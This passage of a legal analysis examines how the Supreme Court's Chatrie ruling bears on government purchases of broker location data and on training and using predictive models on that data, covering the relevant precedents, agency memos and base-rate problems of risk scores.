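Google's users looked up their own Location History, much as they might consult a diary, and Kagan thought this relevant. Nobody consults a broker's file about themselves, but that difference is probably not enough to defeat a privacy claim, since phone owners never look at cell-site records either, and *Carpenter* protected those.

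Leaving names out of the records is unlikely to help the agency much. Police received two hours of Chatrie's movements before they knew who he was, and Kagan described the search as access to the location records, without relying on whether they named him. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government but still urged the Court not to rely on anonymity at the early stages or on the short period the records covered. Kerr thought there was probably no search, but his reason was that Chatrie had opted in.

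All of this concerns records that police demanded from a company. Whether the answer changes when police buy the records is a separate dispute, on which Solove says "Maybe".

### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Gorsuch would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine, which he thinks have no basis in the amendment's text. He asks whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects", and reads "effects" to mean personal property. Chatrie could view, edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google called it "your information" in its terms and promised to guard it against unauthorised access. Gorsuch considers that enough to make the data Chatrie's property, even though Google stored it, just as a car still belongs to a diner who hands the keys to a valet.

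Gorsuch's approach is less promising for the million phone owners in the example purchase. They can't see, edit or delete the broker's copy, and most have never heard of the broker. They would have to show that the data belongs to them, but their case lacks the features that made Chatrie's easy.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought *Miller* settled the matter. Google used the data for its own business, including advertising, and told users that it might share their information with the police. Alito argued that even if Chatrie owned a file, he didn't own the historical fact of where he had been. Alito read *Carpenter* as limited to comprehensive records, covering a week or more, that people can't avoid creating. Amy Coney Barrett joined his analysis of the precedents. In her own short dissent, she wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed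 his public movements. Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court shouldn't have decided the case.

The file covers ninety days, well past Alito's one-week line, and includes people's locations in their homes. The dissenters' remaining objection would be that each owner chose to let an app use the phone's location, but the majority rejected that argument.

### The warrant and the evidence

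The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must be specific enough to keep police from searching indiscriminately. Jackson and Sotomayor would have found the later stages of the search unlawful because the warrant let the police decide whose movements and names to ask for. The officers first requested further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted.

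The example purchase would have trouble meeting either requirement, because the agency suspects only a handful of the million owners and isn't investigating any particular crime.

The Court also left open whether prosecutors can use the evidence. Courts often exclude evidence from an illegal search, but under *United States v. Leon* (1984) they generally admit it if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves defective. The trial judge admitted Chatrie's data on that ground, and NC Criminal Law expects him to lose on it again. Exclusion helps only people whom the government prosecutes, so most of the million owners would never have a trial at which to object. Even then, each defendant can challenge only the invasion of his own privacy.

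Two lines of lower-court cases have since tested the ruling. The first concerns tower dumps, in which a phone company hands over data on every device that connected to a mast during a set period. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, citing *Chatrie*, ruled that warrants for tower dumps are unconstitutional general warrants. Federal judges in the state had rejected tower dumps at least once before, according to Techdirt's *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (2026). On 30 November the Justice Department asked the regional federal appeals court to dismiss its appeal against a ruling that a common police surveillance tool was unconstitutional, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026). This was probably the Mississippi case. Dismissal would leave the ruling in place without setting a precedent for the whole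 region.

The second line of cases concerns licence-plate cameras, whose records are also sold commercially. In January 2026, before *Chatrie*, a federal judge in Virginia found that Norfolk's 176 cameras were too few to be unconstitutional, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. That ruling is on appeal. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion, according to *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026). A sheriff's deputy had noticed Melisa Kyle's California plate, searched the database of the camera company Flock without a warrant and found about 50 sightings of her car over a month. He then searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence, comparing the cameras to dragnet surveillance.

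Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and Flock says most of them disagree. But if obtaining 50 sightings from a month is a search, the example purchase is much more clearly one, since it includes about 3,000 points per phone over the same period.

### Searches, shopping, web traffic and addresses

Brokers also sell records that reveal little about people's movements, and the older doctrine still has considerable force for these. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* notes, though they now cover less. The law firm predicts that courts are more likely to protect a record the more its subject treats it as her own, or the more it reveals about her.

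Pennsylvania's highest court considered the privacy of search queries in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, six months before *Chatrie*. Police investigating a sexual assault had a warrant requiring Google to identify anyone who had recently looked up the victim's name or address. Google found two searches for the address, made from John Kurtz's home a few hours before the attack, and his DNA matched. Three of the seven justices concluded that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches. They reasoned that a person can call a restaurant or visit a library instead, and that Google had warned users in its terms that it collected their data. A fourth justice agreed with the result but declined to rule on the privacy question, so there is no majority holding on it.

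Kagan's opinion has weakened both arguments. She refused to ask whether people could manage without a particular feature, and she gave little weight to the fact that users had agreed to it. But her holding covers only location. Even before *Chatrie*, Kerr thought either answer plausible in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He contrasted *Kurtz* with a 2023 Colorado case, *People v. Seymour*, in which the court treated copying someone's search history as a seizure, meaning an interference with his possession of it. The dispute continues in Las Vegas, where Google is fighting a police warrant for data on people who searched particular terms (Aldrete, *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*, 2026).

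**Shopping and payment history.** These records are the closest match to *Miller*, because a customer plainly means to tell a shop what she is buying. Alito wrote that Amazon purchases and Venmo payments still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, but he doubted that the majority could explain why. Card records can show a donation to a church or a bill from a clinic, and few people manage without a card. For now the government has wide access to financial records. Cushing, in *probable cause*, cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol "predictive policing" units analyse Americans' financial activity and tell local police whom to pull over.

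Internet traffic records resemble the dialled numbers in *Smith*, since a computer has to give the network an address before the network can deliver anything. But a month of these records can show which medical, political and dating sites a household uses, and nobody can go online without creating them. Both reasons in *Carpenter* therefore favour protection, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question.

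**Home addresses** have the weakest claim to constitutional protection. Neighbours, employers and delivery firms all know where a person lives, and an address reveals little about what she does there. Nothing in *Chatrie* suggests that obtaining a list of names and addresses is a search. But an agency could use such a list, which has almost no constitutional protection, to identify the people in a file of heavily protected location records.

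## Whether buying data avoids the warrant requirement

Google had to hand over Okello Chatrie's movements because police had served it with a warrant. In the example purchase nobody has to hand over anything. The broker wants the agency's money, and lawyers who defend such purchases think that a willing sale makes the warrant unnecessary. Their argument runs:

1. The broker holds the data lawfully, because phone owners agreed to let apps collect it.
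2. The broker may sell the data to anyone.
3. A willing sale involves no compulsion.
4. So an agency that buys the data does not conduct a search and needs no warrant.

An agency could admit that location data is sensitive and that it would need a warrant to demand the same 9 billion points, yet still claim the right to buy them. Critics see this as a loophole, but a defender would say that police have always been free to accept what people willingly give them.

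Orin Kerr offers the best-known academic defence. In *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021), he argues that the government may buy location data without a warrant. His leading critic, Matthew Tokson, reads this conclusion as limited to present circumstances in *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024).

### The agencies' legal memos

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden in a memo dated 15 January 2021 that it does not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for buying or using commercially available data "for intelligence purposes". The Supreme Court had left national security collection open in that case, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*. The DIA pays another agency to buy phone location data, which arrives with American and foreign phones mixed together, according to Nextgov's *DIA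 Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021).

That ground helps only intelligence agencies, and it would not cover a model that scores people for ordinary crimes. It is uncertain even for those agencies, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that officials need a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in the name of national security. An intelligence purpose therefore doesn't by itself remove Americans' Fourth Amendment protection.

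Chad Mizelle, then the top lawyer at DHS, made a broader argument in an internal memo that BuzzFeed News obtained. He wrote that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in location data linked to an advertising identifier if they consented to give it to a third party. He added that *Carpenter* does not apply to data on commercial sale. But he also suggested ways to "minimize the risk" of a constitutional violation. Agents could limit searches to set periods, get a supervisor's approval for long ones and try traditional techniques first. They could follow a single phone only if they had individual suspicion or the search was relevant to an investigation. These suggestions imply that he did not think the Fourth Amendment was plainly irrelevant. The example purchase would not meet most of them.

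Mizelle also thought officials could combine the data with other information, such as the weather, to spot trends and make "more predictive" decisions about resources and targets in immigration enforcement. The predictions he described concern places and trends, which is far more limited than scoring a million individuals.

The third memo, released by the ACLU in January 2026, is a heavily redacted two-page document from ICE. Venkatesh and Yu (2026), in *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data*, write for the ACLU that ICE "appears" to distinguish *Carpenter* because brokers attach the data to advertising identifiers, not to names or phone numbers. They infer this argument from the unredacted text, which explicitly relies on the third-party doctrine. Cox (2026), in *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods*, quotes the lawyers' statement that people can't expect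 privacy in information "voluntarily disclosed to third parties". On this reasoning, phone owners disclose the information willingly because they could delete the apps or switch off location services.

*Chatrie* has badly weakened both of ICE's grounds, because the Court rejected the claim that disclosure was voluntary and didn't rely on names when it found that a search had occurred. The agencies' remaining argument is that buying data is different from demanding it.

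Even government officials have not agreed on how *Carpenter* applies to purchased data. According to Tokson, IRS officials had concluded that app data falls outside *Carpenter* because users disclose it voluntarily, but the Treasury's inspector general questioned this in 2021. Baumohl reports that the intelligence agencies had no formal common position on *Carpenter* when outside advisers reviewed their purchases in 2022.

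### Whether phone owners consented

A person who lets a weather app read her location has not agreed to let the police have it. Tokson argues that the explanations people see when an app asks for access are often incomplete or misleading, and typically don't mention that the data may be sold to other companies. He also argues that private contracts don't determine constitutional rights. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a driver could expect privacy in a rented car even though the rental agreement didn't list him.

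Sobel thinks the government should win but agrees with Tokson here. *End-Running Warrants*, Sobel's 2023 article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, concludes that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the location records that brokers sell, and that accepting an app's terms of service is not consent to a search.

Kerr, by contrast, thinks the Fourth Amendment should not protect information that its owner leaves open to someone else, and that the Court decided *Carpenter* wrongly, according to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a Michigan Law Review essay on his 2025 book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the woman agreed to government use, because she lost her claim when the app received her coordinates. The position is consistent, but six justices have now rejected its result for phone location data.

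The premise can then establish only that the broker obtained the file lawfully, and even this is uncertain. Mizelle's memo records that the broker did not independently verify that each piece of data came from an app with valid terms of service. The department relied on the broker's guarantee that the collection was lawful. Cox has found apps that kept collecting location data after users opted out.

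### The landlord's key

A detective who buys the spare key to a tenant's flat from the landlord and opens the door with it has still searched the flat, even though the landlord held the key lawfully and sold it willingly. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord's permission could not replace a warrant to enter his tenant's house.

So the seller must hold the data lawfully, sell it willingly, and have the authority to give up the privacy of the person concerned. Courts let a flatmate consent to a search of shared rooms because she lives there too, but a landlord cannot consent just because he owns the building. A broker shares nothing with the million phone owners, and Sobel concludes that it cannot consent on their behalf.

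*Laundering Data*, a 2022 article by Rahbar in the Columbia Law Review, proposes a general rule that if an agency would need a warrant to demand certain location records, it should need one to buy functionally equivalent records. Rahbar set the threshold at seven days of records because *Carpenter* did. *Chatrie* removed that threshold, so the rule would now cover a single afternoon of records.

The defenders answer that a key opens a home where the tenant still lives, while the file is the broker's own record of past events. If the landlord instead let himself in out of curiosity, photographed the tenant's letters and later sold the prints to the police, he would have wronged the tenant, but the police probably wouldn't have conducted a search by buying them. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court allowed prosecutors to keep papers that private parties had stolen from a man's office.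 How information reaches the government can therefore matter a great deal, which is a problem for Rahbar's rule.

The example purchase looks more like the prints, since the agency receives a fixed set of past records. A subscription that lets an analyst look up any phone in continuously updated data is closer to the key.

### When a private party has looked first

Sobel relies on cases like the one about the stolen papers. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a private party opened a misdelivered carton of films and gave it to the FBI, whose agents watched the films on a projector. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a package, and a federal agent then examined what they had found. Under the Court's rule, officials don't conduct a search when they examine what a private party has already examined and voluntarily handed over, as long as they look no further.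 The agent in *Jacobsen* stayed within that limit, but the agents in *Walter* exceeded it because nobody had played the films before.

Several lower courts have continued to apply the private-search rule since *Carpenter*. In *Kleiser v. Chavez* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that officials needed no warrant to use location data that a disgruntled employee had given them. The court treated the private-search rule as separate from *Carpenter*'s holding.

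Sobel thinks a data purchase meets both conditions because courts presume that open-market sales are voluntary, and brokers thoroughly examine and process their data before selling it. The claim about examination is weaker. Gravy Analytics's software may have sorted the woman's phone into a marketing group, but with billions of signals arriving each day, probably no one there looked at where she went on a particular Tuesday. If automatic sorting counts as examining, the agency is only looking at data the broker has already examined. Otherwise the agency is the first to examine her movements, just as the FBI agents with the projector were the first to watch the film.

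Data brokers sometimes analyze the data they sell. After the George Floyd protests of 2020, Mobilewalla used phone data to publish a report on the protesters' race, age, gender and home towns. Its chief executive said employees did it out of curiosity. An agency that studied 90 days of each protester's phone data would learn much more than this report, which described only crowds.

An agency can also combine the file with its own records and learn things the broker never knew. Sobel answers that the agents in *Jacobsen* also had other information about the suspects, and the Court still found no additional search. But *Jacobsen* is a weak precedent for 9 billion location points, because the agent's chemical test could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and the Court thought nobody had a legitimate privacy interest in that. Ninety days of movements would reveal almost entirely lawful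 activity, including visits to clinics, churches and other people's bedrooms.

### The paid informant

Police have long paid informants without needing a warrant. Friedman notes in *Private Data/Public Regulation* that the law has mostly left such private help unregulated, though he thinks technology has since transformed policing. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a man who confides in an associate takes the risk that the associate will report him. Paying for a tip therefore doesn't make it a search. But the phone owner never confided in the data broker and has probably never heard of it. After *Chatrie*, she doesn't take the kind of risk Hoffa took just by using a weather app.

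If police send an informant to open a suspect's desk, he is working for them, and the Fourth Amendment applies as if an officer had opened it. Justice Gorsuch restated this principle in *Chatrie*, writing that a search also occurs when officials "enlist private parties" in the task.

Whether government demand can turn a broker into the government's agent is a question that Kerr set aside in 2021, because he thought it unclear how the rules on private parties acting for the state apply to sales of records. Sobel took it up and considered three routes:

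- The government might be responsible for the original collection of the data or its sale to the broker.
- It might have induced the broker to sell.
- The companies might be performing a public function.

He rejected all three and argues that even a very large profit does not make a sale involuntary. That argument is persuasive when the broker had already assembled the file for advertisers before the agency sought to buy it.

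The argument that buying data avoids the warrant requirement is less persuasive when the vendor works on the case, because an employee who helps officers track a chosen person looks a good deal like someone police have enlisted. The Missouri State Highway Patrol used a tracking service called Fog Reveal to investigate the murder of a snake breeder, Ben Renick. Officers worked closely with a Fog Reveal employee to pick out one phone that had been at the scene and trace everywhere its owner had gone in the previous month. The owner was the Renicks' babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing. In a similar investigation, the patrol got an average of 263 location points a day on one phone, more than twice the rate in the example purchase.

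Tokson compares the practice to hiring a photographer. The police could not pay a contractor to take infrared pictures that reveal the inside of a house, because the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that officers conduct a search when they do this themselves. He thinks a court would probably treat the contractor as a state agent, and that the homeowner's privacy would be violated in either case. Courts have long refused to let officials do through others what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. In 1927 the Supreme Court told judges to watch for violations by "circuitous and indirect methods". The comparison is exact if police commission the data, but looser if the pictures were already for sale, as they are in the example purchase.

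### The newspaper anyone can buy

A detective who buys a newspaper isn't searching the people in it, because every other reader can learn the same things. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), where an undercover officer had bought obscene magazines in a shop open to the public. Mizelle's second ground depends on treating location data as publicly available in the same way.

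Tokson argues that the location data police buy isn't really available to the public. The companies that sell tracking services to police typically sell only to governments, and some work hard to keep the services out of public view. Subscriptions cost from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Advertisers can buy location data too, but in large anonymised blocks that the sellers haven't prepared for following individuals. An ordinary person could not buy a record of a neighbour's movements.

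Some location data is easy to buy, however. Reporters in Germany easily got hold of 3.6 billion location points, and the example purchase is a large block of the kind that advertisers buy. Tokson's second argument applies even if the data is for sale. The Court has repeatedly found a search where officers did something that a private person could have done but normally wouldn't. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), a border agent squeezed a bus passenger's bag. Other passengers might have handled the bag, but people don't expect them to feel it for its contents. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), officers took a drug-sniffing dog to a front porch where any visitor could have knocked. On this reasoning, the government can't avoid the warrant requirement just because some firm could buy records of the woman's movements.

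This second argument is the better one, because under a test based on availability, people would have less constitutional protection the more data brokers sold. Justice Kagan objected to a similar test in *Chatrie*. The government suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of active Google account holders had switched on Location History, and she asked how anyone could know in advance which features were protected if protection depended on their popularity. A test based on how many customers a broker has would create the same difficulty.

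### What the wording of Chatrie implies

None of the Supreme Court's opinions in *Chatrie* discusses government purchases, so both sides must argue from language written for a case about a warrant. Kagan writes that police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the data, and that they intrude on a protected interest when they "demand the information". An agency that buys data gains access to it without demanding it, so each side can cite one of these phrases.

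Elsewhere her statements of the holding favour the critics. She writes that police conduct a search "when they acquire that information" and invade the user's privacy "when they access his Location History". Police who buy the data both acquire and access it. She also writes that phone users should not be viewed as sharing information with third parties "which then can be freely passed on to the government", and a sale is one way of passing it on. Alito, in dissent, described the majority's rule as requiring a warrant whenever police "access any cell-phone location information from a third party", which would include buying it. But a dissent has no legal force, and a dissenter has a motive to make the majority's rule sound broad.

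The agencies can fairly reply that Google was answering a warrant, so the case involved compulsion, and that lower courts need not follow remarks that go further than the case required. *Carpenter* is also more helpful to them. The Court said in that case that the government must get a warrant "before compelling" a phone company to turn over records, and in 2020 a federal appeals court read the decision as concerning only searches that the government had compelled.

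Kagan's reasoning is harder for the agencies to answer than her choice of verbs. She worried that the government could look up anyone's past movements, in public and private places, whenever it chose. An agency that holds 90 days of data on a million phones has the same power, and no company is in a position to insist on a shorter list, as Google did. But a judge could still limit *Chatrie* to compelled disclosure without contradicting its holding.

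Within two weeks of the decision, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) wrote in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the Court had not addressed purchases but seemed to have laid the foundation for ending them. They think the privacy claim may be even stronger when a flashlight or prayer app quietly sends data to brokers than when a user knowingly turns on a Google feature, and they see little sense in letting a payment decide the matter. They still expect the government to turn to other arguments, including ICE's point about advertising identifiers. Laperruque works for CDT, which campaigns against these purchases. Solove's "Maybe" is more cautious.

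Kerr's essay and book both came out before the ruling, but the ruling does not affect part of his argument. In the book, he defends leaving purchases alone mainly on the ground that they are still uncommon, an argument that would hold even if people had a full privacy claim in the records.

### Why judges seldom see the question

Kerr thinks that courts should tighten the rules when a new technology greatly expands the government's power, and loosen them when it greatly reduces that power. According to the Michigan essay, he finds too few purchases, and too few court cases about them, to justify a new rule yet. The available figures cast some doubt on this. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, up from 982 two years earlier, and the Supreme Court considered the technique important enough to rule on. Three DHS agencies ran at least 71,000 queries on purchased location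 data in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. One investigation can produce dozens of queries, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the purchases are hardly rare. They may also become more important, because Google moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it, while brokers still have files that an analyst can search by area.

The reviewer mainly attributes the shortage of cases to the agencies themselves, which take extraordinary steps to keep purchases out of court documents. Some vendors' contracts also forbid government customers to use or even mention the purchased data in legal proceedings. Such a clause protects the vendor's product from publicity and keeps the purchase from a judge who could rule on it. An investigator who accepts the clause can still use the data to find a suspect, then look for other evidence to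 show a judge.

In 2018 ICE used Venntel data to find phones crossing the Mexican border where there was no official crossing. The phones were probably in a smuggling tunnel that came up in a closed Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona. ICE told the local police, who stopped the restaurant's owner, Ivan Lopez, in his car and found large quantities of drugs. ICE officers then got a warrant for the restaurant and found the tunnel. The police left the phone tracking out of their records and at first attributed the stop to an "equipment violation". A defence lawyer with only those records would have had no reason to challenge the purchase of the data.

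People the government never prosecutes face a different obstacle. To sue in federal court, they must show an actual or imminent injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had intercepted their communications or were certainly about to. The woman with the weather app would similarly need to prove that her phone's identifier was in the agency's file, which only the agency and the broker could confirm. The ACLU sued for documents in 2020 and did not publish the two redacted pages of ICE's legal reasoning until 2026.

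In 2023 Sobel wrote that courts had yet to rule on whether the practice is constitutional. In July 2026 Laperruque and Ringrose thought courts were still unlikely to settle the question soon, partly because of the secrecy and slow litigation. *Chatrie*, for example, began with a June 2019 warrant and is still unfinished. A defendant such as Lopez would be well placed to bring a test case because his liberty would be at stake, but he would first have to find out that the officer who pulled him over knew about the phones.

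## Whether training and prediction are limited once the data is held

Suppose nobody manages to challenge the purchase, and the 9 billion points now sit on the agency's own drive. Its lawyers could tell the data scientists to start training on this reasoning:

1. The agency holds the data lawfully.
2. The Fourth Amendment limits how the government gets information, not what it does with information it already has.
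3. Training a model is a use of information the agency already has.
4. So the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit training.

Ordinary police work gives some support to the view that a government can train models on data it lawfully holds without further approval. A detective who lawfully took a box of receipts from a crime scene can reread them a year later, or ask an accountant to look for patterns in them, without going back to a judge. Training a model seems to be a similar search for patterns on a larger scale.

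No US court appears to have ruled on whether training a model on people's records is a search under the Fourth Amendment. The argument that the amendment doesn't limit training on data the government already holds therefore depends on rulings about other subjects. It fails if the purchase itself was an illegal search. If the purchase was lawful, the argument's weak points are the claims that the amendment doesn't restrict later use of the data and that training is only a later use.

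### Searching data the government already holds

FBI agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami at Kennedy Airport in September 2011 as he was about to fly to Turkey. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government disclosed only afterwards that its evidence came partly from surveillance under Section 702, a law that let intelligence agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. When a target corresponded with someone in the United States, the agencies collected and stored both sides of the correspondence.

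The leading decision on searching such a store is *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court held that the agencies had lawfully collected nearly all the emails in the case, but it rejected the government's claim that lawful collection allowed it to search them freely. It treated a search of the database for a particular person as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable in its own right.

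They relied partly on cases in which lawful possession did not by itself permit a search. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest generally need a warrant to look through it. In *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), agents seized nine computers in a tax investigation and kept trying new search terms until they found evidence that the owner supported Chechen terrorist groups. The Ninth Circuit held that they needed a new warrant for the later searches.

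The size of the database also mattered to the judges. By 2011 the agencies were collecting nearly 250 million emails a year under Section 702, so analysts may never have read many of them. The judges thought that searching such a database on the chance of finding something about one person was closer to using a general warrant than to rechecking evidence already in police custody. An FBI agent who checks the bureau's own case files is arguably doing traditional police work, but a request to search the NSA's far larger archive raises different concerns.

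The judges left open whether these searches need a warrant. In early 2025 the trial court held that a warrant is presumptively required when agents search with an American's name or other identifier. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) notes that no court had held this before. The government hadn't explained how getting a warrant would have hindered agents whose searches were spread over many months. The special court that supervises the surveillance had held the opposite in 2024, and an article in the national-security law publication Lawfare objects that the 2025 ruling "stands alone". The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026). Section 702 lapsed that June (Masnick and Cushing, *backdoor searches*), but the constitutional question about stored data doesn't depend on that law.

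How far *Hasbajrami* applies to purchased data depends on why the purchase was lawful. If phone owners gave up their privacy when an app read their coordinates, a later search would not invade it, but *Chatrie* has undermined that argument. If the purchase was lawful only because the broker sold willingly, the owners may still have a privacy interest in the file, as Hasbajrami did in emails that the government lawfully held. The willing sale is the agencies' best remaining defence of the purchase, but it gives them less protection when they search the data. A purchase justified by an intelligence purpose has a similar weakness. If the Defense Intelligence Agency let police search its database of American phones for burglary suspects, the judges' concern about who is searching what would apply directly.

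### Keeping the file

In 2003 Army investigators copied the hard drives of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, under a warrant for evidence about a client. They kept the whole copy, including Ganias's own financial files, which the warrant did not cover. In 2006 federal agents got a new warrant for those files and found evidence of tax evasion. A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit ruled in 2014 that keeping the files so long had been unreasonable. The full court upheld his conviction in 2016 because the agents had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they could keep the files.

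*Ganias* therefore points to a possible limit on retention but does not establish one. *Hasbajrami* is less helpful to critics, because the judges thought storage had "little significance in its own right" while the emails still served their original intelligence purpose. They added that data kept for a domestic prosecution might be different. An agency that keeps records of a million people's movements in case they are useful for training a future model would have trouble naming a continuing purpose.

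A strict retention rule would do little to hinder the example purchase, though. Brokers sell data that is already old enough to label, so the agency could buy the file, train the model and delete the data within weeks.

### Whether training is a search

A database search returns someone's records, whereas training returns 51 numbers and doesn't require any official to see the records. Orin Kerr's work suggests that this difference is decisive. He argued in a 2005 Harvard Law Review article that a computer search happens when data is exposed to a person, not when a machine processes it. His *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) extends this to scans of huge databases. In his view, the extent of the search depends on what the filter is set to show people, not on how many records the computer scans.

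Under Kerr's approach, the legal status of a training project changes from one step to the next:

| Step in the example purchase | What an official learns | Is it like a database search? |
|---|---|---|
| Software reduces each phone's points to 50 features | Nothing about any individual | Barely |
| Staff match charged people to their phones | Which phone is whose, and so where that person went | Yes |
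| Software adjusts the weights | 51 numbers about the whole group | Barely |
| Software scores each owner | One number per person, if someone looks | Yes, for the people whose scores appear |

If 2,000 of the owners faced charges, staff have to find those people in the location file, and *Hasbajrami* treats that sort of lookup as needing its own justification. An agency could automate the matching so that nobody sees the results, but it would then need another way to check whether the matches were right.

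Kerr's approach isn't settled law, and parts of *Chatrie* could support a broader one. The majority opinion repeats the Court's earlier statement that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" that officials obtain. Justice Gorsuch defined a search as looking over or through something to find something, and he counted the police's own examination of Google's data as a search in addition to Google's. A training program similarly looks through every row to find a pattern. But the majority was discussing how police got access to records, and Gorsuch's definition helps only people who can show that the records are their property.

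A dispute about Section 702 offers a closer comparison. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by critics of the programme, describes a "filtering" tool that let the FBI pick out Americans' communications from data it already held. Agents who used it skipped the records, approvals and audits that Congress had required for searches. The Justice Department shut the tool down in early 2025, but according to press reports, a still-classified 2026 opinion found that the FBI was using a similar one. The rules on searches applied to the software even though it was called a filter. But those rules are statutory, and the tool showed agents individual people's messages, which a training program need not do.

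Training alone is probably not a search under current law, but the lookups before it and the scoring after it could be.

### Drawing inferences

Critics sometimes answer that a prediction is itself a search because it reveals things the file doesn't state. They can cite *Kyllo v. United States*, in which police measured the heat coming off a house and inferred that someone was growing marijuana under lamps. The government said the officers had only measured heat outside the walls. The Court answered that the need to draw an inference doesn't excuse a search, and it repeated this in *Carpenter*.

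But in both cases police had first obtained information they weren't entitled to. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Kyllo* that the issue was the measurement, not the reasoning that followed. A detective who infers a suspect's habits from lawfully obtained papers doesn't conduct a new search, and neither case makes the inference a search when a computer draws it.

The inferences an agency can draw from data matter more when it buys the data than once it holds it. In *Carpenter*, the Court judged the intrusion by what police could deduce from records of which cell towers a phone had connected to. An agency that plans to predict people's future crimes from their location data would struggle to argue that the data reveals little about them.

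### Deleted files, memorised records and bought scores

If the agency deletes all 9 billion points and keeps the model, it is left with 51 numbers, about 400 bytes, which can't contain anyone's movements. The woman who checked the weather in her kitchen contributed one row in a million, so removing her would barely change the weights. She has little privacy interest in the model itself, so she would have to object to the purchase or the training, which have already happened. Deleting the data doesn't make either one lawful if it was unlawful at the time. Scoring anyone takes 90 days of that person's movements, so a court that restricts access to new location data also restricts use of the old model.

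Larger models can memorise some of their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to repeat hundreds of passages from its training text, some containing people's names and phone numbers. A neural network trained to predict a phone's next location might memorise people's movements in the same way. An analyst could enter two places where he knows a woman was, and the network might fill in the rest of her week. Two points were enough to single out 69% of people in a file covering a million. If the network answers correctly because it has memorised her record, the agency still holds that record in another form, and entering the two places is a lookup. Deleting the original file would then achieve much less than it seems to. The agency could test for this by trying to extract known records before it deletes them, but no constitutional rule requires it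 to, and outsiders can't run the test without the model.

In the third arrangement, the agency never holds the data. A vendor collects it, trains the model and sells only scores, much as the makers of Beware sold threat ratings to police in Fresno. A vendor that builds its product for the general market probably isn't acting for the government, so its training isn't a government search. The inference cases are most useful to critics here, because a score computed from someone's movements gives police a conclusion drawn from records that they would need a warrant to demand. If officers without a warrant couldn't have a contractor point a thermal camera at a house and report only that someone was probably growing marijuana, it is hard to see why they could buy a score that only rates a person "high risk".

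The agencies could reply that a score reveals no location, and that police have always been able to ask a private firm for its opinion. This argument is stronger if the vendor already sells the same score to other customers. But an officer who relies on the score must explain to a judge why it justifies suspicion, which is difficult if the company keeps the formula secret.

### How much suspicion a score can justify

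American law generally requires police to have individualised suspicion, meaning facts that point to a particular person's involvement in a crime, before they interfere with that person. Officers need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts they can state, for a brief street stop, and probable cause for an arrest or a warrant. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a bar and its bartender, but the Supreme Court held that this didn't let them search every customer, because being near suspected crime does not by itself give police probable cause to search someone.

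In this hypothetical, 100 of the million phone owners will commit the offence within the year. The agency's model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Will offend | Won't offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 people flagged, only 90, or 0.9%, are offenders. The model flags 90% of the 100 offenders, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, which is 9,999 people. A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as 99% accurate, though a model that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate.

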